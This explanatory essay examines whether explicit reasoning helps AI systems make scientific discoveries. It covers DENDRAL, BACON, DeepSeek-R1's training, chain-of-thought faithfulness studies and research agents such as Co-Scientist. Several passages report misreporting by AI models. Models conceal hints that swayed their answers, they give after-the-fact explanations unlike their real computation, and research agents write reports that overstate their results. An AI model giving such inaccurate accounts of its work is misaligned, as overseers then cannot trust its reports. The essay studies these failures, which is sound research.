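Krenn and his colleagues give the example of a computer that finds the best material for a battery. The discovery could transform the industry, but chemists might learn no principle they could use on another problem. Hempel could reply that they can ask the oracle about the other problem too. If the oracle were perfect and never ran out of time, he would have a strong case, and the main loss would be that people's curiosity went unsatisfied.

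Real predictive models make mistakes, and their users need to know when to expect them. A record of past accuracy helps only while conditions stay similar. The tide tables that failed on the Norfolk coast in 1953 had been reliable for years, but anyone who knew they allowed only for the Moon and Sun would have known not to trust them in a gale.

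## What counts as explicit reasoning in an AI system

A system that states its reasoning may let users see when not to trust it, but only if the stated steps are the ones that led to the answer. In AI research, "explicit reasoning" can mean applying rules to a list of candidates, using rules of thumb to search for a law, writing out steps in words, or proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check. These differ greatly in how much a reader can rely on the stated steps.

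### Rules applied to candidates: DENDRAL

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a scientific problem on which to study how people form hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and sorts the charged fragments by mass. A chemist then has to work out what the original molecule was. Lederberg was helping NASA look for life on Mars and wanted to identify compounds that nobody had catalogued on Earth. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) tells the history of the resulting program.

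*Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the three stages in which DENDRAL worked. It first searched the spectrum for signs of particular groups of atoms, and listed the groups that might be present and those that could not be. It then generated every molecule that fitted these lists. Finally, it predicted a spectrum for each molecule and ranked the molecules by how well the predictions matched the measurements.

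Ketones, which contain a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen (C=O), show how the rules worked. A chemist gave the program three. The chain tends to break on either side of the C=O group, the resulting fragments can lose the C=O (a mass of 28), and sometimes a hydrogen atom moves to the oxygen while part of the chain drops off. For three ketones with eight carbon atoms in a row, these rules predict fragments with the following masses:

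| Candidate | Break beside C=O | After losing C=O | After hydrogen moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-octanone | 43, 113 | 15, 85 | 58 |
| 3-octanone | 57, 99 | 29, 71 | 72 |
| 4-octanone | 71, 85 | 43, 57 | 86, 100 |

In another account of the program, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum print a spectrum with peaks at 57, 71, 72 and 99, all at least 30 per cent as high as the tallest. It has no peak at 113, and the peaks at 58, 85, 86 and 100 are tiny. The molecule is 3-octanone. The tallest peak is at 43, which the rules predict only for the two wrong candidates, so a chemist who went by that peak alone would have picked one of them.

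The team also proved that its method generated every possible molecule exactly once. In one session, a chemist supplied ten facts about a compound with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O, and the program returned 47 possible structures. If the correct structure was not among them, one of the ten facts had to be wrong, barring a programming error, and the chemist could check each fact to find the wrong one.

In a small test against chemists, DENDRAL solved a problem that a postdoctoral researcher got wrong, then failed on one that the same researcher had narrowed down to two structures. Lindsay and colleagues attribute its success mainly to its specific knowledge of chemistry rather than its simple reasoning. Acquiring that knowledge was slow. At a second session on ketones, the chemist described two effects that had not come up at the first. The team later wrote a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, that inferred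 chemical rules from known molecules and their spectra, so even this early reasoning system came to depend partly on learning from data.

### Heuristic search for laws: BACON

DENDRAL knew the rules of its field and looked for a molecule. BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, looked for the rules themselves. It used a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, that contain no physics:

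- If two quantities rise together, try their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, try their product.
- If a quantity stays the same, report it as a law.

Here is how the heuristics lead to Kepler's rule, with the orbit's size a and period T in the same units as before:

| | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 1.52 | 5.20 |
| T | 1.00 | 1.88 | 11.86 |
| a/T | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
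| a²/T | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| a³/T² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Since a and T rise together, the program tries a/T. This ratio falls as a rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets a²/T. That rises as a/T falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets a³/T², which is constant.

Each step has a stated reason, unlike the random changes in symbolic regression. But people had already chosen the two quantities that matter and supplied clean values for them, whereas Kepler had to find out for himself which quantities were worth comparing. The steps show how the program reached the formula, but not why planets follow it.

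### Written steps in a language model

A language model has no fixed list of rules. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use them later.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, print an example from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of this equation, where a is greater than 1:

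√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squared both sides twice and reached

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

The model then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning to check its steps. This was sensible, because squaring can add false solutions. If a is 3, the squared equation has four solutions that add up to zero, but only x = 1 satisfies the original. The general answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

A mathematician can check a language model's written reasoning line by line, as a chemist could check DENDRAL's. But DENDRAL's rules determined its answer, whereas a language model's answer need not depend on the steps it has written.

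### Machine-checked proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, every step has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by a fixed set of rules. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start from the definition of "even", by which the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n. The distributive law turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), which is even by the same definition. Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if one is missing, no matter how obvious it seems to a person.

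A small program checks the proof, so a reader has to trust only that program and not whoever wrote the proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Cornelio and colleagues warn that people or programs can introduce errors when they translate an informal problem into formal language.

### Hidden computation and later explanations

A model can also combine facts in steps without writing the steps down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of an intermediate step, because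 changing the representation changed the answer as expected. But the step was not explicit, since users could not see or correct it.

They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. Internally, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. An explanation that a model writes after answering may therefore give a valid method without describing how the model reached the answer.

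### How language models learn to reason

Current reasoning models learn in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and so many worked solutions. Some pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

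The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all of which a computer could mark. To train a version called R1-Zero, the company had the model write 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

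advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

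Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason at this stage. Over about 5.3 million attempts, its answers grew longer and began to include checks on its work and alternative approaches. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

But the reward did not depend on whether the steps were sound. Cornelio and colleagues point out that models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps, which such training would still reward. They also cite experiments in which models improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random, though the improvement depended on the base model. This suggests that reinforcement learning sometimes draws out abilities the model had already gained from its training text.

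#### Why "reasoning or data" is a poor choice of words

A reasoning model learns to reason from an enormous dataset of text, questions with known answers, and the results of its own attempts. The title of Schmidt and Mahesh's essay contrasts reasoning with data, but it would be more accurate to contrast measurements of one kind of system, such as proteins, with general training that scientists can apply in many fields.

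That version still supports much of their argument. Materials scientists can use a language model without first collecting trillions of tokens, because someone else has already collected them. But the argument is weaker for fields that lack good measurements, because they often lack problems with reliable answers too, so a model cannot be trained on them as it is on mathematics. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to mark automatically, and its science questions were all multiple choice, mostly in chemistry and biology. *DeepSeek-R1* describes tasks without a reliable way of checking answers as an open challenge for the method. Reasoning learned on checkable problems may well carry over to these fields, but researchers have to test this in each one.

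### Whether the steps have to be written

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into one step. Writing out intermediate results gives the model more steps. The effect on answers to scientific questions varies and can be large.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 offers a fairly clean comparison, because the same model could answer either directly or after reasoning at length in writing. With written reasoning, its score rose from 68.0 to 78.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and from 23.3 to 61.3 per cent on the mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used. The gain on GPQA Diamond was probably smaller because many science questions depend on knowing a fact, and writing more steps does not supply a fact the model never learned.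 The model could probably write a few steps even in its direct answers, so these figures may understate the total benefit of written reasoning.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tested the value of written reasoning by giving research agents part of the record of an earlier successful attempt at the same task, including its reasoning and results. One or two steps from the record were enough to improve the agents' performance when they were training a machine-learning model to predict chemical properties. But they needed nearly the whole record to improve at identifying an unknown molecule or the ions in a solution, the tasks that most resemble discovery.

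The reasoning steps that help a model do not have to be readable, or even in words. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. The final, more readable model scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.8 per cent for R1-Zero, though the two models also differed in other ways.

In late 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a model's internal state back into it in place of written words. On a test that required planning through a network of logical statements, a small model scored 97.0 per cent with this method, compared with 77.5 per cent when it wrote out its steps. On school arithmetic problems, it scored 34.1 per cent with Coconut and 42.9 per cent with written steps. A system may therefore need intermediate steps without needing to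 make them explicit. Researchers can still justify requiring written steps on the grounds that other people can check them.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

That justification depends on what researchers call faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model then switched to A, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned the hints less often on GPQA than on easier questions. The unfaithful accounts also tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

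Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one river was longer than another, for example, and then asked the reverse. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and invented a plausible argument each time. At least on simple questions of fact, this failure is much rarer in some reasoning models. GPT-4o mini failed on 13 per cent of the pairs of questions, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

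A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing out any reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that on harder tasks, a model that needs written steps to reach its answer has to reveal them. When they changed the hints so that the model had to calculate something before using them, the calculation appeared in its reasoning. This is encouraging for science, where many problems need long calculations. It is less reassuring about matters of judgement, such as why a model favoured one hypothesis over another, because a preference can affect the answer without any calculation.

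The best way to check whether a step matters is to change it. If an agent writes that it rejected a hypothesis because a measurement was too low, researchers can run the agent again with a higher measurement. If the agent still rejects the hypothesis, the stated reason was probably not the real one. Lindsey and his colleagues made the same kind of intervention when they replaced Texas with California.

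### Discovery without new measurements

Faithfulness matters much less in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Mathematics is also the clearest case of discovery by reasoning alone, and in late 2026 AI systems settled several of its best-known problems.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

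The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while preserving addition and scaling. For example, a rotation of three-dimensional space about a vertical axis moves most points, but points on the axis stay there, and horizontal arrows from the centre stay horizontal. The axis and the horizontal plane are called invariant subspaces because the operator never moves anything out of them.

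In any space with a finite number of dimensions, and at least two, every operator has such a subspace if the coordinates can be complex numbers. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this remains true in a Hilbert space, the kind of space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. Its vectors can be infinite lists of complex numbers, provided that the squares of their sizes add up to a finite total. One operator on this space shifts every entry along by one place:

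(a, b, c, …) → (0, a, b, …)

This operator leaves no single direction unchanged. But it turns every list that begins with zero into another list that begins with zero, so these lists form an invariant subspace.

The question was whether every operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. The operator must stretch vectors by no more than some fixed factor, and the subspace must include its own limits. In the 1970s Per Enflo had found an operator with no such subspace, but in a different kind of infinite-dimensional space, one that has lengths but not the angles that make Hilbert space easier to work with.

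Claude's paper constructs such an operator on Hilbert space. Applying it repeatedly to any nonzero vector produces vectors that can be scaled and added to get arbitrarily close to every vector in the space. The only closed subspace that contains the starting vector and everything the operator makes from it is therefore the whole space.

Two days later, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An internal model had constructed spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere if sharp bends are allowed, but not if every bend must be smooth. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

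The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November, shows most clearly why examples alone are not enough. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line. The positions of these zeros affect how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had already calculated more than ten trillion of these zeros, all on the line, and still did not consider the hypothesis proven.

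In 1914, John Littlewood proved that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is sometimes too low. The estimate is slightly too high for every large value of x that anyone has checked, and mathematicians expect the first exception near 10³¹⁶, far beyond the reach of direct counting. A data-driven model would therefore wrongly predict that the estimate is always too high.

These results show that AI reasoning can produce new knowledge without new measurements, but not that the reasoning was independent of data. Cornelio and colleagues report that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after training on a million problems translated into Lean. Not every good mathematical system depends on formal proof. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Aletheia, in which one part writes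 proofs in ordinary language and another checks them for flaws, solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week.

### Why a derivation cannot replace a measurement

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Mathematicians can choose their premises, but the truth of a premise in natural science depends on how the world works. If proof assistants had existed in 1900, one could have confirmed every step from the equipartition theorem to the predicted heat capacity of nitrogen, and the prediction would still have differed from the measured value.

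Scientists also have no agreed set of axioms to start from. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of quantum mechanics and gravity, which are incompatible in their present form. This matters for automated proof because in ordinary logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. They conclude that training a model with Lean, as mathematicians do, cannot work for scientific discovery in general.

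Reasoning can still lead to a discovery in natural science if the necessary measurements already exist. Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit, for example, explained existing observations. An AI system that could reason well about the existing literature might make more discoveries like this, but it could not tell from the literature alone whether an untested drug works. Google DeepMind calls validation the growing bottleneck for this reason, and notes that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow.

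### Whether reasoning can come from language alone

Mathematical proofs are made of symbols, so it is unsurprising that a system trained mostly on text can learn to write them. A more ambitious idea is that it could also learn to reason about the physical world. Many cognitive scientists assume that good reasoning requires an internal model of objects, causes and motion, and that language merely communicates the results. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet et al., June 2026) argues that the success of AI scientists would suggest that this assumption is wrong, and that reasoning can emerge without an explicit world model.

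They propose that language may already contain a compressed representation of the world, which a neural network learns to search and recombine. They compare this with the history of flight, in which inventors tried for centuries to copy flapping wings but succeeded with fixed ones. Their claim is conditional, because they also say in the same paper that current AI systems used on their own can assist but not reason. They expect groups of agents with tools to overcome this limitation.

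Ríos-García and colleagues were not replying to this paper, but their findings suggest an objection to it. They classified the steps in agents' written records, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing and revising. In 68 per cent of the records, an agent obtained evidence and then went on without using it. Agents revised a belief because a test had contradicted it in only 26 per cent of the records. Some of these agents still completed their tasks, so success does not show that a system succeeded by reasoning. This makes the argument from successful AI scientists to reasoning without world models much weaker.

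This objection also has limits. The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model, which newer models have since overtaken, and it relied on a language model to do the classifying. More importantly, the records contain only what the agents wrote. Models often leave out what influenced them, so an agent may have used some evidence without mentioning it, just as Claude did with the hint about the professor.

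The argument of Jimenez and colleagues has two further problems. First, their agents run code and test ideas against data, so language alone would not explain a success. Second, a model can contain a representation of the world that nobody designed or wrote down. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough changes to its surroundings must have learned one. A successful AI scientist might therefore show only that a world model need not be explicit, and not that reasoning can do without one.

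## How research agents that reason have performed

Schmidt and Mahesh's main example of an agent that reasons is Google's Co-Scientist. Google announced it in February 2025 and published a full account in *Nature* in May 2026. Laboratories have tested some of its proposals, so it is better evidence than a benchmark with known answers for judging claim (c), that systems which reason explicitly discover more.

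### How Co-Scientist arrives at a hypothesis

A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain disease, and can add ideas or restrictions. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six specialised agents, all built on the Gemini language model. A supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks and, as Google Research explained at the first announcement, decides how much computing power each task gets. The work then goes round a loop:

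1. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, while a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search covers more ground.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and novelty, as a journal's referee would.
3. A ranking agent pits hypotheses against each other in simulated debates.
4. An evolution agent combines and refines the winners, and a meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates and writes the final proposal.

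The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use for players. In the usual version, the expected result of a contest depends on the difference between the ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If a match can transfer at most 32 points, the favourite gains about 8 by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

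Co-Scientist rates hypotheses much as chess players are rated, except that a language model judges who wins each debate, so a high rating means only that a hypothesis stands up well to argument. Most of the system's computing power goes into checking claims against published papers and databases of drugs and proteins. These checks can remove a hypothesis that contradicts a known result, but not a false one that is plausible and consistent with the published literature.

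### Drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

*AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* reports an early test on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Three of five existing drugs that Co-Scientist proposed killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in patients, and the developers warn that the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

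Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, and compared its choices with his own. He picked two drugs from his reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate.

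Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chose better than Peltz. If two of the five work, a random split into a group of three and a group of two will put both working drugs in the larger group three times in ten. The success rate is more impressive, since presumably few existing drugs would help scarred liver tissue.

Google has since connected the system to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues had it design a safer recipe for an MXene, a type of material only a few atoms thick, which a semi-automated reactor then followed. The product was layered and resembled the target, but the team has not confirmed its atomic structure. Chemists will want that confirmation before they count the recipe as a success, because the A-Lab's earlier claim to have made 41 new compounds was disputed.

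### The gene-transfer case

Schmidt and Mahesh's example involves phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A tail usually fits only one species of bacteria, or even one strain.

Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which spread by exploiting phages and can take antibiotic resistance genes with them. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study a family of islands that make their own heads. They had found one of these islands, nearly unchanged, in seven species from five genera. If tails fit only one species, it was hard to explain how the island had reached the others.

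#### What the Imperial team found

In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report activating a chromosomal island in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The island hardly spread to other *Klebsiella* and did not reach other species. An earlier experiment with a similar island had produced more than a hundred times as many transfers, so the team looked for the reason.

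The phage that activated the island had short tails, but the island's heads need long ones. Electron microscope images showed tailless heads, about 45 nanometres across and full of DNA, among the remains of the burst bacteria. The team mixed these heads with tails from phages that infect *E. coli*. The heads and tails joined outside the cell, and the combined particles could inject the island's DNA into other species, with the tail determining which ones. The researchers call this "tail piracy".

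#### What Co-Scientist was told and what it proposed

The team tested Co-Scientist before publishing these results. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés as saying they deliberately gave it a question they had already explored in their own experiments. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that they used a short prompt. The prompt asked how the islands that make their own heads could spread across bacterial species.

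Two days later, Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top one matched the team's finding that the islands use the tails of diverse phages, which lets them reach more hosts. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

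#### The earlier paper

Google did not need access to his computer, because the same laboratory had already published much of the answer. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, had shown that these islands make everything except the tail. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that Co-Scientist received this paper. With the paper in hand, the hypothesis follows from a short argument:

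- The islands need only a tail from a phage.
- The tail decides which bacteria a particle can enter.
- Nearly identical islands live in many species.
- They therefore probably use tails from phages of many species.

Penadés agreed that everything had already been published, but said it was scattered and Co-Scientist had put it together. At the time of the 2023 paper, the researchers thought that the islands could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it was not working from that assumption. The team also tried other AI systems available in early 2025. According to the New Scientist article, none found the answer, even though some had been given the paper that contained it.

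The popular comparison between Co-Scientist's two days and the laboratory's ten years is misleading, because much of the laboratory's time must have gone into deleting genes, growing strains and measuring transfers, none of which Co-Scientist did. Co-Scientist did not discover the tailless heads either. Penadés and colleagues write that their earlier results had led them to suspect that the islands used tails from other phages, and that they did the experiments to find out. Google DeepMind writes that having the insight earlier would have saved the team years, but this depends on how long the team had worked without it.

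This is good evidence that an agent can combine scattered findings into a correct hypothesis when experts have asked a precise question. But it is a single case, and people heard about it because it worked. Gottweis and colleagues add that some of the other four hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If any of those hypotheses turns out to be right, it will be stronger evidence, because no one knew the answer beforehand.

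### Robin and GALILEO

In these tests, Co-Scientist mostly proposed ideas. Robin, an agent from FutureHouse, also interpreted experimental results and used them to decide what to try next. It worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye deteriorate.

In Robin, agents called Crow and Falcon search the literature and another called Finch analyses data, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Robin proposed helping the retina's supporting cells to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People carried out the experiments and Finch analysed the measurements. Robin then proposed a follow-up study of gene activity, which pointed to a possible new drug target. Robin's best candidate drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Nature Asia reports that nobody had proposed the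 drug for this condition before, and that it still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

The experiments provide stronger evidence for ripasudil as a treatment than for the value of Robin's reasoning. A pharmacologist with a list of drugs that affect the same process might have chosen ripasudil without any chain of argument. To find out whether the reasoning helped, the researchers would have to test candidates from a simpler search alongside Robin's.

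*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system with a tighter loop between design and experiment. It selects targets for new treatments and designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A robot makes the peptides, and laboratory tests measure their effect on cells. Over five rounds, the system changed which targets it favoured and which tests it ran when results went against it, and it eventually produced a general rule for designing the peptides.

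### What 25,000 runs show about agents' reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for this behaviour in more than 25,000 runs of simpler agents, on tasks from eight domains. Four domains mainly required the agent to follow a known procedure correctly, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to make a molecule, required searching through many possible routes. The other three required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it had to identify a molecule from its spectra, the kind of problem DENDRAL solved in the 1960s. In another, it had to work out which ions were in a solution before the sample ran out. In the third, it had to infer the wiring of a hidden circuit.

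The researchers combined each of three base models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, none still current) with two common scaffolds. The agents were reliable on the easier procedural tasks, but even the best combination scored below 60 per cent on the broadest versions of the spectra and ion problems.

#### Reasoning ability and success

To find out what made the difference, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the models separate questions on each domain, some about facts and others requiring reasoning. They turned the answers into measures of ability with item response theory, which takes account of how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that

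P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of answering it, and a model two units better has an 88 per cent chance. The researchers then used these abilities, together with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed:

| Factor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 41.4% |
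| Domain and breadth of the task | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |

Models that reasoned better on the test questions also completed more of the scientific tasks, and their reasoning predicted success better than any other factor. This supports Schmidt and Mahesh's belief that reasoning matters.

The figures are less informative about scaffolds. They are shares of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, and they depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. GPT-4o was about a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much weaker, whereas the two scaffolds did similar jobs and neither ran a tournament of hypotheses. A comparison of two similar models, with and without Co-Scientist's whole apparatus, might give the scaffold a far larger share. Yu and colleagues improved a small model's score on NewtonBench by changing only the scaffold.

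#### How the agents handled evidence

The study's other half was the analysis of the agents' written records. Besides classifying the steps, a language model marked which ones depended on which, so the researchers could count the records that contained certain patterns:

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Evidence obtained and then ignored | 68% |
| Hypothesis stated but not tested | 53% |
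| No belief ever updated | 71% |
| Belief revised after a test contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These numbers are worrying, but the 68 per cent is the share of runs in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of all results that agents ignored. An agent that overlooks one result in twenty, and collects twenty results, has a 64 per cent chance of overlooking at least one. Ignoring a result may also do no harm when the task is to carry out a routine procedure, and such tasks had the highest rate, at 82 per cent. The rate was 60 per cent in the domains that required hypotheses. Human scientists overlook results too, so a similar analysis of laboratory notebooks would make the figures easier to judge.

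The labels have a further weakness, because the model that assigned them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three under test.

The stronger models knew more and carried out procedures more accurately, but their records showed much the same pattern of untested claims and unused evidence as the weaker models' records. So the ability that predicted success seems to be different from the habit of testing and revising claims, which the records lacked. Answering reasoning questions well may have been enough for these tasks, or the stronger models may have weighed evidence without writing it down.

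Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that until developers train models to reason scientifically, the way such agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. That standard is reasonable for claims nobody will check, but experiments can also justify a claim. Chemists came to accept August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene because it explained their experiments, even though he said the idea came from a daydream about a snake. Similarly, if a laboratory confirms an agent's proposal, the confirmation counts even if the agent reasoned badly, though bad reasoning means the laboratory will test more proposals that fail.

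### Whether logs make research reproducible

The logs that Schmidt and Mahesh count on to make research reproducible let someone repeat an agent's analysis, but an agent started again on the same problem may not succeed again. On the spectra and ion problems, Ríos-García and colleagues found that the chance of every attempt succeeding fell below 5 per cent after four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed five times in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

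A successful run may therefore have been lucky, and readers would need the logs of failed runs as well. These matter even more when the agent is analysing noisy data. If it tests 1,000 false hypotheses and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, about 50 of them will appear to be true. With a complete log of one of those 50 analyses, readers could reproduce the result without learning that it was false. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central register in which every AI-generated hypothesis would be entered before anyone tests it, so that readers could see how many had failed.

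Logs also omit what happens at the laboratory bench. Bisht and colleagues point out that experienced researchers know which published recipes need undocumented adjustments and which suppliers' chemicals behave inconsistently. People handled the cells in Robin's experiments, and the agent could record only what they told it.

A more modest advantage of the logs is that they make mistakes easier to find. Ríos-García and colleagues needed the agents' records to look for evidence the agents had ignored, and few human scientists write down every idea they drop.

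### Agents that do AI research

AI research is a useful comparison because its experiments run on computers. An agent can try an idea, measure the result and try again without waiting for cells to grow. If slow laboratories were the only obstacle to automated discovery, agents should do well at it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether agents could invent a method for training AI models as good as one that people had recently developed. The agents had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence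 of invention.

The comparison is severe because Epoch AI picked a method that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A randomly chosen researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The overstated reports are more damaging, because they would mislead a laboratory that relies on an agent's own summary to decide which ideas to pursue.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions, which is a good way to stop models from remembering the answers. Their July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reports that the agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have been hard to please when judging rival answers to their own questions. Since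 the agents could build and run the experiments, their weakness was most likely in deciding which experiment would answer the question and what its result meant.

### The case against autonomous discovery

Bisht and colleagues argue that such failures will not disappear with larger models or better scaffolds. They accept that agents are useful as assistants and that they may work alone in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They object to the idea that an agent could run a whole investigation in natural science, from choosing the problem to interpreting the experiments. They cite the study of 25,000 runs, but two of the paper's five authors also worked on that study, so it isn't independent support.

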